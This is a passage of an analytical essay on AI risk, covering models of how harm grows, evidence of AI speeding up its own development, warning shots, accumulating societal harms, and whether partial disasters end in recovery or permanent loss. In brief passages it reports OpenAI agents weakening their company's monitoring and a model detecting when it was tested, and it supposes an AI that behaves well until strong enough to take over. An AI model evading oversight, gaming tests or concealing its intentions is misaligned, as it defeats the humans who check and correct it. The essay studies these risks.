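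The model leaves out several things that could make matters worse. One is that a response can fail. If each attempt takes a year and has an even chance of working, then half the time the response takes at least two years, by which point the limit is $4.1 trillion when d is 2 months. AI may also have undiscovered abilities that already put the largest possible harm far above any harm seen so far. The most serious omission is an AI that behaves well until it is strong enough to win. In that case no harm passes $1 billion beforehand, so the response never starts and the formula does not apply.

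The model also leaves out defence, which could make the outcome better. Suppose the harm AI could do without new protections doubles every two months, but better protections halve it every three. The combined doubling time is

1/(1/2 − 1/3) = 6 months

so a year's delay leads to a limit of $4 billion instead of $64 billion. Christiano's claim that AI will speed up safety research amounts to a hope that protections keep up in this way.

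### The pace of progress in late 2026

Nobody has measured d, because tests of AI measure ability rather than harm. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many tests into one scale. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the method estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability, so models can be compared even if they were not all run on the same tests.

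According to Epoch AI, the best score on the index had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, which was ahead of that trend and 5 points above the previous record, or about four months of progress at the old rate.

A single model can also be far ahead of a steady trend. *Over eight months of progress in two* reports that Claude Mythos Preview scored well above the trend on Anthropic's own version of the index, while Claude Opus 4.7 was only about 1 point above it. Forecasters did not expect progress to be so fast. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a Forecasting Research Institute survey from April and May 2026, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80% success. AI could complete 1.5-hour tasks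 at that success rate when the survey opened, and Mythos Preview had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before it closed.

The best evidence that AI is speeding up its own development comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. It attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR is confident that faster growth in the computing used to train models does not explain the acceleration.

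These estimates are uncertain. The acceleration is only 1.4 times when METR includes other developers' models, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative before publication. Much of the remaining evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, which AI may learn more easily than other work. But even a modest acceleration matters in the response-lag model. If d falls from 4 months to 2, the limit after a year rises from $8 billion to $64 billion.

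Google DeepMind's account of its AI progress changed within weeks. In October 2026 the company reported no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing and investment. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that on 29 November the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. AI could have become more useful in the meantime, but his remark, made in an interview, included no measurement to compare with the October figures.

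Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms, rather than more computing, have driven most of the recent growth in AI capabilities, though he still considers computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research. If Kaplan is right about algorithms, outsiders can't judge the pace of progress by counting chips, and limiting the computing used to train each model would slow progress less than they might expect.

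The record so far supports parts of both accounts of takeoff. AI has become very capable while world output has grown at close to its usual rate, as Yudkowsky expected. But there have been many limited failures of the kind Christiano hopes to learn from, such as when OpenAI agents weakened the company's monitoring in 2026. Christiano's economic test remains undecided because world output has not yet doubled in either four years or one. In an earlier pilot survey of 18 people by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave a 20% chance that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029, and the median superforecaster (a forecaster with an excellent record) gave 8%.

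### Do warnings lead to action?

A disaster, or a near miss, helps only if people respond to it. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* lists what a warning needs to bring about restraint in AI development. It must come early enough and be shocking, sudden and unexpected. People must also blame AI for it and want less AI as a result, and someone must have a policy ready.

Many disasters would fail this test. People might never find out that AI helped cause a pandemic, and companies could argue that the world needed better AI to develop vaccines. After a cyberattack, the obvious remedy would be more AI for defence. But a response can reduce harm without slowing AI. Better defences against epidemics would save lives whatever caused the next one, although they would do little to stop an AI trying to take control.

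The response to COVID-19 gives little reason for confidence that governments would respond well to a warning. The pandemic caused between 15 million and 35 million extra deaths, yet governments have done surprisingly little to prepare for another, even with simple measures such as stockpiling protective equipment. In *Will there be warning shots?*, which accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares point out that research to make viruses more dangerous continued largely without restriction, even though scientists could not rule out that a laboratory accident had started the pandemic. A shock can also provoke a strong response against the wrong target. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with them.

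Some early disasters help engineers prevent later ones. A fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 during a test in 1967, and NASA's engineers identified the probable causes, including damaged wiring and an atmosphere of pure oxygen. Six of the seven crews NASA later sent to land on the Moon succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI developers cannot learn from failures like this, because they do not understand their models well enough to trace bad behaviour to its cause. Developers instead retrain the model until the behaviour becomes rare, which may hide the problem without solving it.

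OpenAI acted on a warning in September 2026, when it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). OpenAI did this before any disaster had happened, which the response-lag model does not allow for. But it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the interruption was short. The system card for that model, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, reports more signs that the model detected when it was being tested. Good test results are therefore harder to trust, and developers are more likely to miss the next warning.

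Companies also set thresholds so that they can act before harm occurs. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, almost four months later. If d is 2 months, the largest possible harm nearly quadruples in that time.

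Governments have acted on visible, specific harms more readily than on general warnings. On 2 December 2026, an amendment to the European Union's AI Act began to ban apps that create fake nude images of people. The same amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). President Trump announced a task force on AI in October but told foreign leaders in November that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported.

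The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the first of the postponed duties will apply about 80 months later. With L = 80, the response-lag model gives a limit of about $100 billion if d is 12 months, and more than all the wealth in the world if d is 4 months.

Regulators can move much faster after a shock. They grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of its second crash. But they knew exactly which aircraft to ground, and airlines had others to fly. A government that wanted to stop a dangerous kind of AI would have to identify the systems involved, some possibly in other countries, and persuade companies and rivals to give up technology they had come to depend on.

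## Separate harms that weaken society together

A society responds more slowly to one harm if others have already exhausted the people who have to respond. A country might survive a wave of fraud, a large cyberattack or mass unemployment if it faced only one of them, but not all three in the same few years. Two philosophers have argued that AI could cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential) through a combination of such harms, even if no single harm came close to causing one.

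### The accumulative hypothesis

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two routes to such a catastrophe. On the *decisive* hypothesis, the catastrophe is an abrupt, enormous event. In the standard example, an AI far more intelligent than people has the sole goal of making paperclips, and it takes over the world's factories and power stations to make more of them. Each resource it seizes makes it better at seizing the next, and nothing stops it. On the *accumulative* hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society over time, until a triggering event causes a collapse from which society can't recover.

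In the decisive case, a single AI system that can reach everything causes the damage. In the accumulative case, many AI systems each damage part of society, such as the news or the banks, and the damage spreads wherever those parts depend on one another. None of these systems has to be superintelligent or try to take control.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative route with a "perfect storm" set in 2040. It combines manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, economic disruption and loss of rights. In this scenario, personalised propaganda and deepfakes have made rational public debate almost impossible. Criminals use networks of hijacked household devices to attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to make deadlier pathogens. Democracies watch their citizens almost as closely as dictatorships do, so people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed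 before 2025, and the richest 0.1% own more than 70% of the world's wealth.

Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts bring down financial markets that were already unstable, and riots follow. Years of disinformation have divided people so deeply that governments struggle to restore order. They are too busy with crises at home to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

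By the time of the attack, society has lost most of its *resilience*, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as the ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries, but expects society to become more fragile overall. A fairly small shock could then cause a collapse. The scenario illustrates this claim poorly, because an attack that blacked out parts of three continents would be a disaster even for a resilient society.

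### A polycrisis without a final trigger

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, divides a similar argument into three claims: AI will cause several kinds of harm, these will interact so that the total is much worse than the sum of the parts, and the result will "cause or constitute" an existential catastrophe. Bales assumes that no government or company dominates the world, that change is slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI has unlimited ambitions. The argument therefore does not rely on the kind of AI that the decisive hypothesis requires.

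The harms interact mainly by reducing society's ability to deal with problems of any kind. Bales describes four ways this could happen:

| What weakens | How AI could weaken it |
|---|---|
| Political stability | Unemployment and inequality cause unrest, and frustrated people who had hoped to join the elite try to overthrow it |
| Spare capacity | Responding to attacks and accidents uses up money and staff, as COVID-19 did in British hospitals |
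| The will to act | Rich people can pay for private hospitals and guarded homes, so those with the most power feel the least pressure to fix anything |
| Shared knowledge | Disinformation and rapid change make it hard for people to agree on what is wrong |

In the accumulative hypothesis, a triggering event makes a weakened society collapse. Bales's account doesn't require such an event, because the combined harms may already be the catastrophe. For example, a few governments or companies could use AI to gain lasting control over everyone else while disinformation and unrest kept others from stopping them. Some institutions would then be stronger than ever, and humanity might have lost its future gradually rather than on a particular day.

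People could also lose control gradually by handing too many decisions to AI. A weakened society could fail to stop an AI takeover that a healthy one would have prevented. Concentrated power would make a takeover easier, since an AI would have fewer rivals to defeat. Bales mentions a similar explanation for why Spain conquered large parts of South America, where power was concentrated, more easily than North America, where it was spread among many groups.

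Interactions can also reduce harm. Bales concedes that a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation, which would prevent other harms, and that a society in crisis might become warier of AI. Bales sets these possibilities aside to examine how things could go badly wrong, and so argues that a polycrisis is possible but says little about how likely one is.

### From fraud to an outage and back

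One harm could worsen another. Suppose that AI-generated calls from fake bank staff become so common that people ignore any call or message that appears to come from their bank. Hackers then break into a real bank's payment system. To contain the attack, the bank has to persuade its customers to change their passwords, but many think the warning is another scam. The hackers keep using stolen passwords, and a repair that should have taken two days takes a week. Shops that can't accept payments lose a week's sales and lay off some staff. People who have just lost their jobs are good targets for fake job offers and loans, so fraud increases and the cycle repeats.

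Fraud lowers trust, low trust slows the response, the slow response deepens the economic loss, and the loss leads to more fraud. Each of these four links is plausible, but the cycle as a whole may still be weak. If each link passes on 70% of the effect, only 0.7⁴, or 24%, of the original harm comes back after one round, and all the rounds together add about a third to the original harm. The cycle can grow by itself only if at least one link strongly amplifies the effect. An outage might do so, because one attack can stop thousands of shops from trading.

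People can also weaken the links between harms. Customers may learn to hang up and call the bank on a number they know, and shops may keep a way to take cash. Nobody has measured how strong these links are in a real society.

### Graded harm up to a threshold

A simple model shows what happens as more kinds of harm interact. Suppose there are n kinds, each of which would do 1 unit of damage alone. Every unit of damage from one kind also adds c units to each of the others. The total damage is then

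D = n/(1 − c(n − 1))

as long as c(n − 1) is below 1. The table uses c = 0.2.

| Kinds of harm | Total if they did not interact | Total with interaction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 10 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 6 | 6 | No limit |

With up to five kinds of harm, the damage is graded. Each additional kind adds damage, but society settles at a new level and could stay there for decades. With six, every unit of damage causes at least one more, so the damage grows until there is little left to lose or something outside the model stops it.

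Society becomes less resilient well before it reaches the threshold. When only one kind of harm is present, an extra shock of 1 unit adds 1 unit to the total. With five kinds, the same shock adds 5. A long blackout could then push society over the threshold by creating a sixth kind of harm, as the trigger does in the accumulative hypothesis. With five kinds of harm, society could also cross the threshold without any such event if c rose gradually from 0.2 to 0.25, for example because companies connected more of their systems to one another.

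In this model, therefore, AI harm can be both graded and all-or-nothing. Suppose that every country suffers five kinds of harm, that damage doesn't cross borders, and that c is spread evenly across countries from 0 to 0.3. About 79% of countries then have between 5 and 100 units of damage, 17% have damage without limit, and the other 4% have more than 100 units but a finite amount. Most countries would have an intermediate outcome, but a country that passed 100 units would very probably collapse.

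Damage crosses borders, and Kasirzadeh uses this to answer the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. COVID-19 began in one region and soon disrupted economies worldwide, so a collapse today could spread in a way that earlier ones did not.

However, harm can spread rapidly without being permanent, and societies survived the global shock of COVID-19. A jump past the threshold would be an existential catastrophe only if the survivors could never rebuild.

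### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. The paper criticises the accumulative hypothesis and Kulveit and colleagues' *Gradual Disempowerment*, both of which describe society sliding towards catastrophe without much opposition. Yet disruptive technology has repeatedly provoked organised resistance. English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike and demanded limits on the use of AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled, which may help them organise.

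People also react to what they expect. A sound bank can fail because its customers believe it will and withdraw their money. Similarly, fear of very powerful AI could change how companies and governments develop AI before any such system exists. Jedlička uses the term *social singularity* for the point at which these reactions become strong enough to redirect AI's development.

A successful resistance movement might win rules that keep the harm at an intermediate level or reverse it. Outcomes might also differ across the world, because the European Union, China and the United States have very different institutions. But resistance could also cause a sudden break. Jedlička imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", who depend on the industry for their income, and radicals who have lost their work or their independence to it. If that conflict became violent, it could do more damage than the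 harms that started it.

The criticism is fair but slightly overstated. Kasirzadeh includes partial recoveries, and one of her open questions is how to recognise when stabilising feedback can no longer contain a crisis. She also mentions resistance to surveillance, although in her account governments respond with more surveillance and democracy weakens. Jedlička accepts that resistance can backfire, since a government that suppresses a revolt may delay change for decades. The Luddites are an example of resistance that failed, since Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death in 1812 and the machines stayed in use.

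### The votes against data centres

The American elections of 3 November 2026 showed that many people do resist. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 local measures in 10 states to restrict data centre construction. Voters sided with the industry only in Harwood, North Dakota. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that 77% of voters rejected data centre development and that citizens rather than officials had introduced more than half of the measures.

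Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, reports that political groups allied with the AI industry spent millions of dollars on the elections and achieved little. Democrats also won control of Georgia's Public Service Commission for the first time since 1996. The effect of data centres on electricity bills had become an issue in the commission's elections the year before. Opponents of data centres were thus gaining positions where they could make rules.

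Local opposition was already stopping data center projects before the elections. It blocked or delayed 75 of them, worth $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026, according to *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion* (Stan, 2026). For the second quarter, *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (TechSpot, 2026) gives 45 projects worth $68 billion. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that opposition stopped 16 projects worth an estimated $64 billion in the third quarter, up from seven projects a year earlier. That count leaves out projects that were only delayed, so the fall from 75 to 16 doesn't show that opposition weakened.

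This is good evidence against scenarios in which the public stays passive. It also shows that some political institutions still work, because citizens proposed rules and won votes, and local governments blocked 11 of the 16 projects (developers withdrew the other five). But it is weaker evidence that people would resist the harms in the perfect storm. Voters were worried about pollution and, according to Betz (2026) in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, about electricity costs and local control. Someone can vote against a data centre for these reasons and still use a chatbot. The opposition also did not stop the industry from building elsewhere. Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* reports that the number of projects starting construction was still rising fast despite the cancellations and bans.

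### Slowing AI without restoring resilience

The best reply to Jedlička is that resistance can slow the adoption of AI but doesn't repair the damage already done. Cancelling a data centre in Ohio doesn't stop scam calls to people in Ohio, because the software can run somewhere else. It also doesn't restore trust in the news or bring back skills that people have lost. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, quotes a specialist in food and water security who warns that relying too much on any one technique reduces resilience. For example, farmers who had let AI plan their planting for ten years might not know how to do it themselves during an outage.

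People also tend to resist the harms they can see. A data centre has an address and needs planning permission, so opponents know where to go and what to demand. Voters have no such clear target when trust declines slowly. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that harms from everyday use may receive less attention because they build up through repetition, often without a single event that clearly breaks a rule.

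In the model of interacting harms, slower adoption reduces the direct damage from each kind of harm, while greater resilience reduces c, the damage each passes on to the others. Suppose one policy halves the direct damage and another lowers c from 0.2 to 0.15.

| Kinds of harm | No policy | Half the direct damage | Weaker links (c = 0.15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 6 | No limit | No limit | 24 |

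With five kinds of harm, halving the direct damage works as well as weakening the links, so a government could not tell from the results which policy it needed. With six, only weakening the links prevents a collapse, while halving the direct damage slows it.

The model assumes that even the smallest harm spreads, which makes it too pessimistic about slower adoption. If a society can absorb small harms completely, slowing AI might keep each one small enough to absorb. A delay also gives people time to build resilience. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists measures that would help, such as checking orders for synthetic DNA, preparing plans for cyberattacks and teaching people to judge what they read, but it describes current efforts as uneven and largely untested. Campaigns against data centres may help indirectly, since neighbours who have organised once know whom to call in the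 next crisis. Whether that makes up for lost trust elsewhere probably depends on how officials respond, because people have a reason to trust their institutions when their vote stops a project, but a reason to lose that trust if a court or a higher government overturns the vote.

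## Whether partial harms end in recovery or permanent loss

Some philosophers and AI researchers doubt that a society badly damaged by AI could stay that way forever. They think a partial disaster would eventually lead, perhaps after centuries, to either permanent loss or lasting safety.

The argument depends on *absorbing states*, which are conditions that nobody can leave once they enter. Extinction is the clearest example because, unlike the ruin of a country, it can't be reversed. If humanity faces the same small risk of extinction every year, it will eventually die out, however often it recovers from lesser disasters.

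### Why partial disasters might only be stages

Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, sorts possible futures into extinction, repeated collapse and recovery, a plateau not far above today's level, and a "posthuman" condition in which technology has radically changed human life. Humanity could in principle leave any of these except extinction. A cycle of collapse and recovery is especially unlikely to go on forever, because every advanced civilisation would have to collapse without everyone dying, and none could ever find a way to prevent it. Bostrom concludes that the cycle is certain to end unless the chance of breaking it falls towards zero fast enough.

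Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, argues that within a few centuries humanity will probably either reduce its risk of destroying itself or lose its future, because it can't survive such a high risk for long. People gained the power to destroy themselves only in the last century, and Ord thinks this power is growing much faster than the wisdom to control it. One of his examples is a Soviet submarine that American warships were trying to force to the surface on 27 October 1962. Its captain ordered the crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and the political officer agreed. That would have been enough to fire it on any of the other three submarines sent to Cuba, but this one happened to carry the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, who refused.

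Yudkowsky and Soares add that permanent loss could come without a partial disaster first, if developers fail on the first critical try. The discussion in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* calls this a failure that "kills the observer". *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) compares the problem to the loss of the Mars Observer, an American probe that went silent in 1993, three days before it was due to orbit Mars. Fuel had probably leaked past a valve during the 11-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. Engineers could use the lesson on later probes but could not recover this one.

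Bostrom's point follows almost entirely from logic, since a risk that never shrinks must eventually come true. Ord's conclusion also depends on a judgement about how large the risk is now. The claim Yudkowsky and Soares add is the most disputed, because it assumes that the most dangerous AI would behave very differently from the weaker systems people can study.

### A model with three states

A small model shows how partial disasters can be both common and temporary. Suppose that in any year the world is intact, damaged or lost, and that it changes state with these chances:

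| Change | Chance per year |
|---|---|
| Intact to damaged | 2% |
| Damaged to intact | 10% |
| Damaged to lost | 1% |
| Intact to lost | 0.1% |

Let I, D and L be the shares of possible histories in which the world is intact, damaged or lost. The shares one year later are

I′ = 0.979 · I + 0.10 · D

D′ = 0.02 · I + 0.89 · D

L′ = L + 0.001 · I + 0.01 · D

If the world starts intact, the shares develop as follows:

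| After | Intact | Damaged | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 87% | 11% | 2% |
| 50 years | 76% | 14% | 10% |
| 100 years | 67% | 12% | 21% |
| 300 years | 41% | 8% | 51% |
| 1,000 years | 8% | 1% | 91% |

A damaged period in this model lasts about nine years on average, and 10 times out of 11 it ends in recovery. The average history goes through about seven damaged periods, and permanent loss comes after 419 years on average, so a historian who studied these disasters one at a time would overestimate how resilient societies are. Roughly two thirds of losses happen while the world is damaged, although it is damaged only 15% of the time. Only 5% of histories reach permanent loss without a damaged period first.

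In the model, faster repair delays permanent loss but never prevents it, because loss is the only state with no exit. Doubling the yearly chance of recovery to 20% raises the average time to loss from 419 to 561 years.

Suppose that an intact world also has a 1% chance each year of reaching lasting safety, for example through an agreement that permanently removes the danger from AI. About 78% of histories then end in safety and 22% in loss. Every history ends in one of these two outcomes, although most include at least one partial disaster.

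The result changes if both the danger and the repairs stop. Suppose all the dangers end at year 50. If people keep repairing the damage, the 14% of worlds that are damaged then recover, which leaves 90% intact and 10% lost. If nobody repairs it, the 14% stay damaged forever. This could happen if the system that ended the danger also prevented change. An AI that enforced peace between countries might keep in place whatever dictatorships existed when it took over.

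The yearly chances are invented, and real ones would not stay constant.

### Why a risk that never reaches zero may never come true

Humanity can face some risk every year and still have a good chance of surviving indefinitely, provided the risk falls quickly enough. If the risk of permanent loss is r₁ this year, r₂ next year and so on, the chance of avoiding it forever is

(1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)(1 − r₃)…

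As long as no single year's risk is 100%, this product stays above zero whenever the yearly risks add up to a finite total. Suppose the risk is 1% this year and shrinks by 5% each year. The risks then add up to 0.01/0.05 = 0.2, and the chance that loss ever happens is about

1 − e^(−0.2) ≈ 18%

More than half of that 18% falls in the first 14 years. The total chance of loss depends heavily on how fast the risk shrinks. It is about 10% if the risk shrinks by 10% a year, but 63% if the risk shrinks by only 1% a year.

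Ord has a similar example, which *What is existential security?* quotes. With a constant risk of 1% a century, humanity would survive for another 100 centuries on average. If the risk instead fell by a tenth each century, humanity would have a better than 90% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. Ord suggests treating risk as a fixed budget that all generations share. *What is existential security?* adds that the risk need not keep falling if it is tiny and the future is finite. A constant risk of 1 in 100 trillion a year would add up to about 1% over a trillion years.

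Risk can also fall too slowly to prevent eventual loss. If the risk is 1% in the first year, half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third and so on, the sum of the yearly risks grows without limit, so loss is certain eventually. But the chance that it has happened is only 13% after a million years, and reaches 50% after roughly 10³⁰ years. We therefore can't infer much about the next thousand years from a proof that humanity must eventually be lost, unless the proof also gives a rate.

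The risk could fall for several reasons. Ord points out that one effort, such as building an institution to manage dangerous technology, can reduce the risk in many later centuries. People may also run out of dangerous things to invent. Bostrom suggests that a civilisation that survived the creation of superintelligence could use it to foresee and prevent other dangers, and that settling several planets would protect against disasters on any one of them. But AI that speeds up research could bring new dangers faster than institutions can adapt, and a long period of safety may make people careless.

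Falling risk makes loss much less likely, but does not by itself produce outcomes between intact and lost. If all three dangers in the model shrink by 5% a year while the chance of repair stays at 10%, only about 3% of histories are ever lost, and all the others end intact.

### What counts as permanent loss

The model treats loss as a single state, but humanity could lose its future in different ways. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people lose their influence over the future and every realistic way of regaining it. These can overlap, but each can happen without the others. For example, people could be healthy and wealthy but have no say in their future, or a few million people could survive a collapse and still govern themselves.

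Humanity has to avoid all three outcomes, and the chance of doing so depends on how much they overlap. If the chance of avoiding each is 90%, the chance of avoiding all three ranges from 70%, if no two ever happen together, to 90%, if all three always do. Multiplying the three figures gives 73%, but this is correct only if the outcomes are independent, which Sienicki and Sienicki do not assume.

They also separate permanent losses that follow a catastrophe from those that don't:

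P(E) = P(C) · (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

Here C is a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, E is any of the three permanent outcomes, and Q is the chance of avoiding all of them after such a catastrophe. If the chance of a catastrophe is 10% and Q is 90%, catastrophes add 1 percentage point to the risk of permanent loss. If gradual disempowerment without any catastrophe adds another 2 points, the total is 3%, and two thirds of it comes from a process that a study of disasters would not cover.

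Better protection can make catastrophes look harder to survive. In the same example, 9 of the 10 percentage points of catastrophe risk are recoverable and 1 is permanent. A policy that cut these to 3 and 0.8 points would reduce both kinds of risk. Yet the share of catastrophes that end in recovery would fall from 90% to 79%, because the policy would mainly prevent the recoverable ones. Judging whether humanity has become safer therefore requires comparing total risk rather than the recovery rate.

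Permanence is also harder to establish than severity. As Sienicki and Sienicki observe, if a society has not recovered by some date, that does not show that recovery is impossible. A ruined society with a 1% chance of recovering each year has a 37% chance of still being in ruins after a century, although it would eventually recover if nothing else happened to it. Showing that a loss is permanent requires identifying what would keep blocking recovery.

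### Rebuilding after a collapse

If a large population survives a collapse, it isn't obvious what could prevent recovery. Bostrom finds it hard to think of a plausible collapse that humanity would survive but could never rebuild from. One of his examples is a disease that kills everyone it infects and wipes out 95% of the world's population, while a few groups isolate themselves in time. That would leave 400 million of today's roughly 8 billion people, twice as many as were alive in the year 1. Even if 99.9% of people died, the 8 million survivors would outnumber the roughly 5 million people who lived just before farming began.

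History gives some further reason to expect recovery. Ord notes that people invented agriculture independently in the Middle East, east Asia, sub-Saharan Africa, New Guinea and the Americas, so civilisation did not depend on a single lucky event. Survivors would also have books, tools, domesticated crops and vast amounts of scrap metal, which the first farmers lacked.

But all the collapses in the historical record were local, and other societies carried on. After a global collapse, no outside society would be left to send help or preserve skills. The survivors might be too scattered to work together, and earlier generations have already used up much of the easily reached coal and oil. The cause might also persist. An engineered disease could keep returning, and an AI that had taken control could stop people from rebuilding anything that threatened it. Past recoveries are therefore better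 evidence about recovery from misuse and accidents than about recovery from harm by an AI with goals of its own.

Recovery is evidence against permanent loss, but it isn't evidence that the final outcome can be partial. If societies always recover from collapse, then collapse is a temporary stage. An intermediate outcome can be final only if something prevents both recovery and further decline.

### Would safety be permanent?

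The safe side of the split may not be an absorbing state either. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne start from the assumption that powerful AI will destroy humanity, and then ask what could prevent it. They describe four "survival stories":

| Survival story | What saves humanity |
|---|---|
| Technical plateau | AI never becomes powerful enough |
| Cultural plateau | People stop AI development, for instance with a ban |
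| Alignment | Powerful AI has goals that don't lead it to destroy humanity |
| Perfect safety | People can reliably stop any AI that tries |

In one model, humanity survives if any one of four stories comes true. If each story has a 50% chance of failing, given that the earlier ones failed, the chance that all four fail is about 6%.

Vredenburgh's reply, *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, doubts that a single survival story would be enough. A technical plateau would rule out superintelligent AI, but weaker systems could still cause society to collapse in the way the accumulative hypothesis describes. In the three-state model, the world would still have some chance each year of moving from "safe" to "damaged", and unless that chance shrank fast enough, every history would again end in loss.

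Vredenburgh also questions whether accidents would push people to act in time. Cappelen and colleagues think a serious accident is more likely than careful reflection to lead to a ban on powerful AI. That is plausible if accidents reveal the danger, but a weakening system can absorb shocks until it reaches a tipping point. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks held less and less cash but could borrow from one another when they ran short, so their problems did not lead to stricter rules. Central banks have since learned to run stress tests, which estimate whether a bank would survive a shock. Vredenburgh wants similar tests for the effects of AI on society, but nobody has developed good ones yet.

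A strategy of waiting for an accident also requires one bad enough to produce a ban but mild enough for people to survive it. If harm from AI is likely to be either very small or very large, with little in between, such an accident may never happen. Vredenburgh also objects on moral grounds that a regulator who deliberately allowed an accident to win support for a ban would be using the victims as a means to an end.

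Small risks can add up across decisions as well as across years. Suppose a government considers 1,000 AI projects, each with a 0.01% chance of causing permanent loss. Each one seems worth approving for its medical or economic benefits, but together they carry a risk of almost 10%. Vredenburgh points out that the precautionary principle, under which governments should avoid actions with a serious enough chance of great harm, might allow every project when each is assessed separately but forbid them as a group. The principle doesn't specify whether to assess the projects separately or together.

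### Could a partial loss last forever?

A bad but stable arrangement is the most serious challenge to the idea that partial harms end in either recovery or permanent loss. Bostrom thinks a plateau could last longer than a cycle of collapses, since a very stable political system might preserve itself by surveilling and controlling the population. Elsewhere in the paper, he counts a sufficiently horrible world tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow as an existential disaster, so such a regime would be a permanent loss rather than an intermediate outcome. Milder cases are harder to classify, such as a world in which a small group holds most of the power forever but everyone else lives fairly well.

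Like lasting safety, such an arrangement would need protection against change. If the chance of leaving it were 0.1% a year, half of all such worlds would have left it after about 700 years. But AI that could make safety permanent, by enforcing laws without tiring, dying or changing its goals, could also make a mediocre government permanent. Suppose that in the version of the model with lasting safety, a damaged world also has a 1% chance each year of becoming permanently damaged. About 12% of histories then end in permanent partial damage, 19% end in loss, and the rest reach safety.

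Control could also be shared. In 2023 Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that AI cannot maintain itself without people, who mine its metals, make its chips and run its power stations. They thought a superintelligent AI would recognise this and try to preserve humanity, so people and AI would depend on each other. They also argued that AI would need a fully automated economy before it could do without people, and that people could intervene at each major step towards one.

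An AI's dependence on human workers is a good reason to expect some warning before it could survive alone, but a weaker reason to expect shared control to last. An AI that needed miners and engineers would have a reason to keep them alive, but not necessarily to let them decide anything. The dependence also shrinks with each job that companies automate, and competition may push them past every checkpoint. Shared control would be permanent only if people kept a role that nobody could automate, or enforced an agreement that did not depend on their being useful.

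Philosophers disagree about how much value such futures would have. Under Bostrom's "Maxipok" principle, people who care equally about all generations should give priority to reducing existential risk. In *Beyond existential risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue that this would make sense only if likely futures were either extremely good or nearly worthless, a view they call Dichotomy and reject. They think that values, institutions and the distribution of power could become locked in during the coming century, and that people can influence which ones do. Such choices could make the long-term future much better or worse without causing or preventing an existential catastrophe.

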